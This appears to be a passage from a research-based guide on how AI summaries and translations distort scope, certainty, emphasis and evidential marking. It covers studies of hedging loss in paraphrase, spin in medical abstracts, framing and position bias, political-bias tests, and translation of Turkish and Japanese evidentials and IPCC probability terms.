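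The absolute rates call for some caution because a search for limitations will find objections to most conclusions, and the rates depend heavily on how the judge weighs them. The systems also chose their own sources, and Gemini cited roughly two to five times as many documents as the GPT models, which gave it more disagreement to reconcile. Not reading sources in full is a likely cause of smoothing that is easier to fix. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues report that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing.

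### Measuring a change in certainty

Scope can be checked largely by listing details, such as the ages and the number of weeks. Certainty is harder to check because a writer can express it through a hedge, a verb such as "suggests", or an attribution such as "according to the authors".

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define certainty distortion as a change in expressed certainty when a model rewrites a text and is supposed to preserve its meaning. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, then

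δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. Neither measures whether the claim is true or how confident the system is.

No one can measure c directly from a text, so Belem and colleagues estimate δ by comparison. They show a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without saying which is which. The model chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". They repeat the question with the order reversed, because models can favour whichever text comes first. If the two answers differ only in strength, they use the milder one. If the answers favour different texts, they count the pair as a tie.

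To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. The people often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, which is read in the same way as the kappa of 0.94 in the audit of AI Overviews. Still, the judge's answers followed the average human answer more closely than a typical person's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34.

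These results support using the judge to measure rates over hundreds of texts, but give much less reason to trust its verdict on a single sentence, about which reasonable people may differ. Random errors by the judge would inflate the distortion rate, because even a slight difference in either direction counts. But these errors should fall about equally in both directions, so a consistent lean towards greater certainty is better evidence of distortion than the overall rate.

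### How often rewriting changes certainty

The main test used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained at least one marker of certainty or doubt. Five models rewrote each sentence in two ways.

| Task | Lowest distortion rate | Highest distortion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 64.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
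| Rewrite it as newspaper science reporting | 44.3% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 38.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered the certainty of the scientific findings about equally often. Llama also lowered the certainty of radiology findings more often than it raised it.

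Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty sources, because a mostly tentative set would leave models more room to strengthen claims than to weaken them. On the scientific findings, four of the five models strengthened 50 to 75% of the tentative texts, while the models weakened only 20 to 50% of the confident ones.

News conventions may explain part of the increase in the newspaper task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini tended to replace "we find" with phrases such as "scientists have discovered". But when Belem and colleagues used the same judge on news texts people had written about the same findings, it found distortion in only 23.9%. The comparison was not controlled, because the journalists had their own editorial aims and may have had more context than the single sentence the models received. Still, it suggests that the models weren't simply reproducing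 the average habits of science journalism, and it limits how much of their 44 to 75% distortion rate could be due to errors by the judge.

Larger models did not solve the problem. On the newspaper task, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher for the full GPT-5.4 than for its nano version. In a less well-validated test on whole documents, the models distorted 15 to 25% of the findings in academic abstracts and 2 to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, they increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it.

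The low rate for whole radiology reports may give false comfort, because an average over every sentence includes many that express no doubt. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, looked only at the places where clinical notes contained wording about uncertainty or absence. They sorted 9,184 such mentions into five levels:

1. certainly absent ("no evidence of pneumonia")
2. probable ("likely pneumonia")
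3. possible ("cannot exclude pneumonia")
4. unresolved ("unclear")
5. mentioned only as something to check ("rule out pneumonia")

Three models then wrote handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. When not instructed to preserve uncertainty, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the mentions into definite statements. The difference can matter to a patient because a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. Two reviewers checked the extraction of these mentions and found it 82% accurate.

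*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. A tester who counted only formal hedges would have missed most of the loss. The same could happen with an English podcast in which a doctor says "I'm not totally sold on this".

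### Rewriting a rewrite

Evidence often passes through several rewrites before anyone reads it. A hospital system might summarise a radiology report, a second tool might put the summary into a discharge letter, and a chatbot might then explain the letter to the patient. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own previous output five times, and they compared every version with the original.

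Most of the damage to the scientific findings occurred in the first rewrite, while damage to the radiology findings accumulated over successive rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the texts after one paraphrase and of 40% after five. Decreases in certainty stayed roughly flat, so the later errors did not cancel the earlier ones. The radiology texts contained about three times as many markers of certainty and doubt per hundred words as the scientific ones, so the models had more markers to lose, although the experiment can't establish that this caused the difference.

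The growth was slower than it would have been if every paraphrase had carried the same risk. If each one strengthened 20% of the texts that were still unaffected, and nothing ever reversed, the share after five would be

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The first paraphrase therefore seems the riskiest even in the medical case. A builder can avoid much of the accumulated error by giving each tool the original report instead of the previous tool's summary. Where that isn't possible, the system should at least pass on the original wording of every uncertain finding.

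### What prompts and temperature can do

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the models' prompt, one after another, first to preserve the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally not to change the certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 64.3% to 41.9% on the newspaper task and from 50.6% to 40.1% on paraphrasing.

Only the third instruction stopped the models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it. They had originally raised it in about 40 of every 100 newspaper rewrites and lowered it in about 25. With the third instruction, they did each in about 20. The average shift was then close to zero, but about 40 of every 100 texts still gave readers the wrong level of certainty. Reporting one patient's "possible" tumour as definite and another's definite tumour as possible would leave the average unchanged but both patients worse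 off. A test should therefore report increases and decreases separately, along with the total, and not just the average.

Other attempts to control certainty through instructions have had mixed results. In a preliminary test for *Paper Pilot* (2026), models polished invented scientific paragraphs under rules against overclaiming. The rules stopped the models from adding superlatives, but 60 to 63% of the revisions still drifted from the evidence, and the models kept removing hedges. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot with 96 research takeaways, describes a procedure with a separate step for rating the strength of the evidence. The ratings had the opposite problem of being too cautious, and the same models did better when asked directly.

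Comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting the ones that change the certainty is probably more promising. Belem and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Their validation results mean that an automated check will sometimes be wrong about a single sentence, so it may be better to copy the original phrase for something like a diagnosis.

Sources give conflicting advice on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important tasks. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion by 9 to 20% compared with a temperature of 1, mostly by making texts sound more certain.

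Both findings could be right. Suppose a model gives "improves" a probability of 0.6 and "may improve" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1 it will write "may improve" in 40% of its summaries, but at 0 it will never do so. If the probabilities are the other way round, a temperature of 0 will keep the hedge every time. Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps only if its most probable wording is faithful. The two studies also used different models and lengths of text, and one measured scope while the other measured certainty. A builder should check both scope and certainty at several temperatures on their own task.

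### Standard phrases for certainty

People who write evidence reviews face the same problem, and some have dealt with it by giving each phrase a fixed meaning. Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, and its guidance ties the wording of a conclusion to that rating.

| Certainty of the evidence | Standard wording, applied to sleep |
|---|---|
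| High | The supplement improves sleep |
| Moderate | The supplement probably improves sleep |
| Low | The supplement may improve sleep |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the supplement on sleep |

Reviewers describe the size of an effect separately from their certainty about it, using words such as "slightly" or "little to no difference", so they can be highly certain of a tiny benefit. Randomised trials start with a high certainty rating, and reviewers lower it for problems such as imprecise results or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Reviewers who found only the invented sleep trial might lower the rating twice, once because the trial is small and its interval wide, and once because the maker paid for it. The certainty would then be low, and the standard wording would be "may improve".

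The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a scale for how probable an outcome is. Its main terms are these.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. A summariser should not replace these terms with synonyms. Changing "likely" to "very likely" raises the minimum probability from 66% to 90%, and changing it to "will" omits a chance of up to one in three that the outcome won't happen.

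Fixed phrases make a checker's work easier. Changing "may" to "probably" in a GRADE summary changes the certainty by one level, and simple software can detect it. But a system can't safely apply the scales to ordinary prose. "Likely" states a range of probabilities in an IPCC report, is an alternative to "probably" in a GRADE review, where it expresses moderate certainty in the evidence, and may mean very little in a newspaper. When a source uses a scale, the system should keep its terms, name the scale, and give the IPCC's percentages beside IPCC terms. If the source uses no scale, the system should keep the source's hedge and not invent a rating.

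### A sleep summary that passes

This version of the sleep summary keeps both the scope and the certainty of the report:

> In one trial, 120 women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia took the supplement or a placebo for eight weeks. The supplement group slept 14 minutes longer on average (95% interval 2 to 26 minutes). According to the trial report, the supplement may improve sleep.

The first two sentences have no hedge because they report what the researchers did and measured. Writing that the women "may have slept longer" would make the summary less certain than its source. The hedge belongs in the third sentence, where the authors draw their conclusion, because it is uncertain whether the supplement caused the difference and how large its true effect is.

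If there is room for only one sentence, the system could write: "In women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia, eight weeks of the supplement may add about 14 minutes of sleep, according to one small trial." This version omits the placebo and the interval, but a reader can still tell whom the finding covers and that it is tentative. Both versions leave out the fatigue result and the maker's funding, so they could give too favourable an impression of the supplement.

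## Finding misleading emphasis and omission

The one-sentence sleep summary leaves out the fatigue result and the funding, but it contains no false claims, so a checker who only compares its claims with the source will pass it. To catch omissions like these, the checker also has to look in the source for what is missing from the summary.

### Three studies out of ten

Suppose researchers have run ten independent studies of a treatment, all of similar quality. Three found a benefit and seven did not. Each study has a 0.6 probability of a positive result if the treatment works and a 0.2 probability if it doesn't. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a null result multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For all ten studies together, the likelihood ratio is

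3³ × 0.5⁷ = 27/128 ≈ 0.21

A reader who starts at even odds and sees all the evidence should end at a probability of 0.17 that the treatment works. But suppose an AI system writes "Three studies found that the treatment works" and links to all three. The claim is true and the links support it, but a reader who knows of no other studies will apply a likelihood ratio of 27 and end at 0.96.

Even five missing null results would outweigh the three positive ones, since 27 × 0.5⁵ is about 0.84. Reporting only the seven null results would mislead readers too, leaving them with a figure below 0.01.

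How much the three positive results are worth depends on the rule by which the system picked them.

| How the three studies reached the summary | Likelihood ratio | Warranted belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The system took three studies without regard to their results | 27 | 0.96 |
| The system looked through ten and gave three positive ones as examples, as it would have done whenever it found at least three | 3.1 | 0.75 |
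| The system looked through ten and reported every positive one | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The ratio of 3.1 is low because ten studies will often include at least three positive ones by chance. The probability of getting at least three is 0.99 if the treatment works and 0.32 if it doesn't. If the system reports three positive studies, a reader who knows that it reports every positive study out of ten can work out that the other seven were null.

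The same sentence could appear in all three cases, so readers need to know the rule. "Three of the ten studies found a benefit" is enough here. If the total number of studies is unknown, the system can state what it searched and how it chose the studies. *REFER* (2025) proposes a related remedy for summaries of opinions, which often fail to represent the full range of views. It prompts the model to reason with frequencies, such as how many of 100 reviewers complained about a product's battery.

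Counting positive results is a crude way to combine studies, because a small study can miss a real benefit. A careful reviewer would average the effect sizes instead, but leaving out the disappointing studies would bias that average too.

### Spin in medical abstracts

The text an AI system receives is often already selective. Researchers usually name a trial's primary outcome, the main thing they want to measure, in advance and treat other results as secondary. Suppose the sleep researchers had named daytime fatigue as their primary outcome. The main finding would be that fatigue did not differ, and the 14 extra minutes of sleep would be a secondary result. An abstract that opened with the 14 minutes and mentioned fatigue in passing could mislead readers about the main finding without containing a false statement.

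Medical researchers call misleading reporting of results "spin". *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) defines it as reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show, whether or not the writer intends this. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of trials with no statistically significant difference in the primary outcome, and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts.

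In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published a randomised trial of how spin affects expert readers. They took 30 abstracts that overstated the benefit of a treatment in cancer trials, and rewrote each without the spin. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, 300 clinicians took part, 150 in each group. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* reports that those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the cancer trial as less rigorous, so they may have sensed a problem without discounting the conclusion enough.

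One of the abstracts compared two breast cancer treatments, A and B, in 400 women. The two versions differed as follows.

| Result | Version with spin | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the cancer progressed: no statistically significant difference | "As effective as" B | "Not more effective than" B |
| Patients who responded: 17.5% with each treatment | Included | Included |
| Length of response: longer with A | Included | Included |
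| Patients who benefited in a broader sense: 42.2% with A and 36.1% with B, not a significant difference | Included | Left out |
| Time until treatment failed: no significant difference | Left out | Included |
| Deaths: 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B | Left out | Included |

### How models handle spin

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same pairs of abstracts to 22 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and asked them Boutron's questions. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, and spin shifted every model's ratings more than it had shifted the clinicians'. Part of the gap may come from how models use a rating scale, since a model that jumps between 3 and 7 will show larger differences than a person who stays near the middle.

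Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it correctly 97% of the time, although the average was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. But even the models that scored above 80% were more easily swayed by spin than the clinicians were. A builder therefore can't assume that a model that can detect spin will correct for it.

Yun and colleagues then had each model rewrite the abstracts in plain language for an American fifth-grader, aged about ten. Three models rated the treatment based on these summaries. Depending on the rater, it scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. These differences are close to those for the original abstracts, so simplifying the text did not remove the spin. It is unclear whether it added any. No lay readers took part, and people might respond less strongly than the models did.

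Prompts reduced the effect of spin on the models' ratings. Telling a model whether an abstract contained spin lowered the difference between ratings of abstracts with and without spin from 3.38 to 1.94 points. Asking it to look for spin and then rate the treatment, in a single prompt, lowered the difference to 1.14. In one example, this prompt cut GPT-4o Mini's rating of an abstract with spin from 7 to 4, but also cut its rating of the version without spin from 3 to 2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the prompt lowering ratings in general.

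The results were weaker on 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. The starting difference was 1.99 points, and asking models to look for spin first helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts. Yun and colleagues tested these prompts on ratings, not on the plain-language summaries, so a builder who adopts one still has to check how it affects the summaries.

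Giving the model more of the source may also help. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a headline's framing changed how misleading and how severe four Chinese models judged it to be. Supplying the article reduced bias in the severity judgments by 54 to 80%. This is another reason to give a medical summariser the whole paper.

### Listing the findings before reading the summary

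A checker can find omissions by first listing the source's main findings and limitations. For a trial, the list should include the primary outcome, the harms, who took part, how long the trial lasted and who paid for it. The checker should read the summary only after making this list, then mark which items it contains. A fluent summary can seem complete, and a checker who reads it first may look only for the points it mentions.

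The checker should take the list from the methods and results, because a list taken from a spun abstract will have the same gaps. In the breast cancer example, someone working from the spun abstract would not know that the deaths were missing. It also helps if two people write lists separately and discuss the differences, because anyone writing a list has to choose which findings count as main ones.

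A short summary will leave out most of the list, so the checker needs a way to decide which omissions matter. One test is whether adding the missing item would change the reader's answer to their question. Someone deciding whether to buy the sleep supplement would probably want to know that it left the women just as tired, but wouldn't need the name of the statistical test.

### Changes in tone and the pull of the first paragraph

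*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured two kinds of change in emphasis. The researchers had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a change of label counted as a change of framing. To measure position bias, the researchers split each original into thirds and used software to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. A summary counted as biased if it scored more than 0.05 higher for similarity to the beginning than to the middle, on a scale where 1 means identical.

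| Model | Framing changed, news | Framing changed, reviews | Start favoured, news | Start favoured, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The averages are 21.86% for framing and 5.94% for position. The models are small or old, and the framing figure probably overstates the harm. Nearly all the changes in the news summaries were to or from neutral, where a small difference in wording could change the label. In the study's example, a customer likes a tablet's apps but complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and is returning it. The label changed from neutral to negative, although most people would probably call the summary fair, since it mentions the apps, most of the complaints and the return.

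The position measure has a similar weakness. The opening of an interview often introduces its subject, so a good summary may resemble the opening more than the rest. Alessa and colleagues also did not test whether either kind of change affected readers.

Attempts to fix one problem often made another worse. When Llama-3-8B summarised each third of a review separately, its summaries covered more of the text overall, but the share that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Making negative words less likely reduced its framing changes from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share that favoured the beginning rose to 18.4%. This method would also be a bad idea for medical summaries, because it could cause them to leave out side effects.

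A builder can test for position bias more directly by placing an important limitation near the start of a document, then in the middle, then at the end, and having the model summarise each version several times. The limitation has to make sense in all three places. If it appears in the summary only when it comes early, the model is responding to its position instead of its importance.

To check emphasis within the summary, the checker can compare the order and space that the source and the summary give to benefits and harms. Suppose a review of a drug has 400 words on benefits and 200 on harms, while its summary has 60 and 5. The ratio has gone from 2:1 to 12:1, and the harms may have moved from the second paragraph to the last clause. The checker can use such changes to decide where to look, but they don't prove that the summary is at fault. A summary shouldn't always copy the source's proportions,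 since a rare but fatal side effect may deserve the first sentence even if the review gives it only one line.

### Swapping the sides of a dispute

AI developers test for political bias by comparing how a model treats opposing views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model checks each response for five faults, including "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one legitimate view or leaving out others when the user has not asked for a single side. OpenAI accepts that emphasis can bias a response even when each fact is correct.

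In OpenAI's test of political bias, its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this is a poor measure of bias in political answers because most conversations are not about politics. The test also excluded web search, so it does not cover how ChatGPT selects sources.

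Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a more direct swap, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair asked for the same kind of help but came from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences near the top mean little, because Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the grader, and the models ran under different settings.

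Graders can also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as an alternative grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one response only observed that the issue was complex, or in which one side received a deeper and more persuasive answer. Claude, as a grader, failed both kinds of pair. A builder should therefore write down whether equal treatment covers depth and evidence, or only politeness and willingness to answer.

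Uneven disclaimers can also mislead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the earlier Opus 4.8 was more likely to treat one side more fully or attach disclaimers to only one of two responses. A summariser could do the same by adding "critics dispute this" after one party's claims and nothing after the other's.

These tests mostly concern essays and opinions, and a model could pass by writing two equally selective essays. A better test for a summariser swaps the names in the source and leaves the evidence unchanged. Suppose that, in a council report on a bus lane, residents argue that it will delay ambulances and shopkeepers argue that it will reduce trade. In the summary, residents "point out" the delays and shopkeepers "claim" the loss of trade. The tester swaps the two names throughout the report and runs the summariser again. If shopkeepers now "point out" the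 delays, the choice of verb depends on the argument, which may be fair if one argument has better evidence. If shopkeepers still "claim" and residents still "point out", the model is treating the groups differently.

### If no summary is neutral

Every summary has to emphasise something, so a critic could say that these checks only replace the system's slant with the checker's. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong version of this case, arguing that a moderate position is still a position and that staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a plain fact can favour one position. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, replying that the current share is 30% may sound like an endorsement of 30%.

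Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They do not conclude that developers should stop trying to achieve it, and they compare ways of getting closer to it. Refusing to answer avoids taking a side, but it may withhold information that people need, such as what their rights are. Presenting every reasonable view is fairer, but the answer can become very long and create false balance. A system can also label an answer as slanted, but this does not remove the slant.

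The breast cancer abstracts support both sides of this argument. Boutron's team rewrote the abstract to remove spin, but "not more effective" is also a choice of emphasis. The data were compatible with the cancer progressing at a rate anywhere from about 26% lower on treatment A than on B to about 14% higher. The trial therefore did not establish that A was as effective as B, or that it was no more effective. The sentence "The trial found no clear difference, and could have missed a modest one in either direction" fits the evidence better than either version, and a checker can recognise this without knowing what a perfectly neutral sentence would be.

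A standard can therefore prohibit particular faults without requiring neutrality. It can require a system to report the seven null studies as well as the three positive ones, or at least disclose how it chose which studies to report. It can require the system to include any finding that would reverse the reader's conclusion, and to treat two parties alike when only their names differ. When two descriptions of the same fact push readers in opposite directions, such as "90% survived" and "10% died", the system can give both.

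The evidence doesn't determine whether a summary of the bus lane dispute should begin with ambulances or with trade. A reader who runs a shop may reasonably want a different order from one who cares for an elderly parent. The system can begin with whatever the reader asked about. If the question is general, the system can keep the order of the council's report and tell the reader so.

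## Checking a translation

Most readers of a translation can't compare it with the original, and a mistranslated sentence can read as fluently as a correct one. The checks on scope, certainty and emphasis still apply, but a person who reads both languages, or software in their place, has to do them.

Translation also causes a kind of error that is less of a problem within one language. Languages differ in what a speaker has to make explicit, so a translator sometimes has to omit something the speaker expressed or add something the speaker did not say.

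### How the speaker knows

An English speaker can say "John is at home" after seeing him, seeing his keys or hearing it from Mary. Some other languages have evidential markers, words or verb endings that show how the speaker knows. Turkish requires one in the past tense. The ending *-di* marks events the speaker witnessed, and *-miş* marks events the speaker heard about or inferred. Japanese speakers often use similar endings, although they are optional. *Yoo* usually marks a judgement based on what the speaker has seen, and *rashi* marks information that reached the speaker less directly, often from someone else.

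A translator working from Turkish into English can drop this information without breaking any rule of English. Translating into Turkish requires choosing an ending, even if the English gives no clue which one is right. A wrong choice could make an honest witness look like a liar. *Eyes do not lie but words do*, an eye-tracking study of 40 Turkish speakers, found that readers interpret misused endings as deceptive.

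Filipović, Brown and Engelhardt, in *Evidentiality in L2 learners and native speakers of Japanese and English*, tested how these markers affect a witness's credibility. They showed 76 people 14 short statements, supposedly from witness interviews, and asked them to rate how certain each speaker was on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the statements contained an evidential ending in Japanese, or a phrase such as "seemed to" in English. In both languages, people rated the speakers of plain statements as fairly certain and the speakers of marked statements at about the middle of the scale. The plain and marked statements described different events, so differences in content may explain some of the gap.

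The bilingual participants also translated the statements, and most used "seem" or "seem like" for all the Japanese endings, which erased the difference between *yoo* and *rashi*. In one sentence, *rashi* showed that the speaker hadn't personally seen how a man looked, but every translator left out the marker and wrote "He looked pale". An English-speaking juror would assume that the witness had seen him.

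The Japanese speakers did not rate *yoo* and *rashi* statements differently for certainty, and the distinction seems to be fading in everyday Japanese. But a lawyer may care more about whether a witness was there than about how sure the witness sounds. Filipović and colleagues expect listeners to infer from the endings whether the witness was there, though they have not tested this.

Professional interpreters have trouble with such words too. Filipović and colleagues cite courtroom research by Berk-Seligson, who found that phrases such as "I guess" and "it seems" make witnesses appear less truthful and less competent, and that these are the phrases interpreters are most likely to add or leave out. Second-hand information seems especially hard to translate accurately. In *Lost in translation, apparently* (Tosun and Filipović, 2022), Turkish–English bilinguals translated first-hand information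 more accurately than second-hand information in both directions.

### One sentence, two translations

Suppose a man applying for asylum says in Turkish, "Askerler evi yakmış". The words mean that soldiers burned the house, and the ending *-mış* (a form of *-miş*) shows he did not see it happen. Here are two possible translations.

| Version | How he seems to know | How sure he seems |
|---|---|---|
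| Turkish original | He heard about it or worked it out | Often less sure than a witness, but he may be certain |
| "The soldiers burned the house" | He saw it | Sure |
| "The soldiers apparently burned the house" | He did not see it | Doubtful |

The plain translation turns a second-hand report into an eyewitness claim. If the interviewer then asks what the soldiers were wearing and the man replies that he wasn't there, he will seem to have contradicted himself. The "apparently" version avoids this, but it may suggest doubts he doesn't have, for example if his mother watched the soldiers do it and told him that evening. In *Source vs. Stance*, Tosun and Vaid (2018) asked Turkish and English speakers to judge how a speaker knows something and how sure the speaker is, and found that the two overlap but are not the same.

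The difference can be large enough to affect a decision. Suppose the interviewer thinks the probability of the burning is 0.30 before hearing the statement, and that an eyewitness account has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a second-hand account has a ratio of 3. The plain translation would raise the interviewer's probability to 0.79, when the original justifies 0.56.

The Turkish verb ending covers both what the speaker was told and what he inferred. "I was told that the soldiers burned the house" is therefore a wrong translation if he came home, found ashes and boot prints, and drew his own conclusion. The translator can ask him which it was, or write "The soldiers burned the house" with a visible note that the verb form marks something he heard or inferred.

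### Different habits of hedging

Even among languages without evidential endings, writers hedge by different amounts. *To hedge or not to hedge* (2011) compared popular science articles in English and German. The English articles used far more hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", especially those that express only possibility, while the German articles preferred words for high probability, such as "probably". German translations of English articles fell in between. A translator who wants natural German may therefore be tempted to turn "maybe" into "probably", which raises the stated probability.

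Pisanski Peterlin, in *Hedging devices in Slovene-English Translation*, found a larger gap. She compared 30 geography articles translated from Slovene with 30 written in English. The translations had 53.7 hedges per 10,000 words, compared with 119.1 in the articles written in English. "May" and "might" appeared as hedges 24 times in the translations and 323 times in the articles written in English. The Slovene authors used a wide range of adverbs for different degrees of possibility, but in English one word, "probably", dominated.

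Slovene authors may hedge less to begin with, so the study doesn't show that the translators removed half the hedges. Pisanski Peterlin compared the 24 uses of "may" and "might" in the translations with the Slovene text, and in about a third of them the translator had added the hedge. One author wrote that in certain cases measures to treat polluted soil were necessary, and the translation said that they "may be necessary". Because she started from hedges in the English, this comparison could not find hedges that had been lost in translation.

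Su, Liu and Cheung (2023), in *Epistemic modality in translated and non-translated English court judgments of Hong Kong*, compared 200 judgments translated from Chinese with 200 written in English. Markers of how probable the judge thought something was appeared 3,862 times per million words in the translations and 4,853 times in those written in English, about 20% less often. Modal verbs such as "might" were about equally common in both, and phrases such as "in my opinion" were more common in the translations. Nouns such as "probability" were much rarer in the translations, at 40 per million words against 234. Su and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the Chinese texts and partly to different judicial thinking, so a low count is not evidence of a bad translation.

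Translators disagree about what to do. Some scholars whom Pisanski Peterlin cites want translated research to follow the conventions of the target language. A reasonable argument for this is that if Slovene geographers know that a flat assertion in their journals is often tentative, a literal English translation will sound more confident to English readers than the author intended. But language editors in a study by Mauranen left hedges alone because they considered them the author's business.

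I think a mediating system should side with the editors. It can't determine how tentative an author meant to be, and a local council could act differently on "necessary" than on "may be necessary". If the system has good evidence about a convention, it can describe that convention in a note.

### "Unlikely" becomes "impossible"

Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, found that the Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 climate report mistranslated "unlikely" with a term that literally meant "impossible". The IPCC uses "unlikely" for a chance of up to one in three, but when 84 Chinese students were asked what probability the Chinese term expressed, 51% answered zero.

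Harris and colleagues then used a better translation of the word and compared the students' answers with those of 110 students in London. The Chinese students read the terms for high probabilities as much weaker than the IPCC intended. Their median was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely", while the IPCC's minimums are 66% and 90%. Only 6% of the Chinese students put the seven terms in the IPCC's order, compared with 37% of the London students. In a second study, with people in city parks, the Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were the same.

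A checker who compares the Chinese and English words would find nothing wrong with "likely", yet readers of the two versions end up with different beliefs. British readers also did badly. Only two of the 110 students gave an answer within the IPCC's range for every term. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) found that printing the percentages beside the terms brought people's interpretations closer to the IPCC's guidelines and made them more alike across languages.

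### What language models do with confidence

The evidence on human translators doesn't show how an AI system will behave. In *CONFI-Lingual*, Chechelnitsky, Ganesh Lakshmy and colleagues had GPT-4o translate English sentences that expressed confidence into another language and back into English. They ran 3,570 of these round trips across 17 languages, from Arabic and Japanese to Quechua and Scottish Gaelic.

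To score each sentence, they trained a model on data about how many people were willing to rely on an answer that used a given phrase. They then compared the original sentence's score with that of the sentence that came back. The score was roughly unchanged in 74.6% of cases, rose in 15.2% and fell in 10.2%. In one case where it fell, "I'm pretty certain it's" came back from Kannada as "it may be surprising that".

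The 74.6% figure can't show how often GPT-4o preserves confidence. Chechelnitsky and colleagues counted a score as changed if it moved by more than one standard deviation of all the changes, which was 0.0321. Under that rule, some sentences will nearly always count as changed, however small the changes are. If the changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of sentences would count as changed. The scoring model's average error was also 0.314, about ten times the threshold, although errors that affect both versions of a sentence equally would cancel out.

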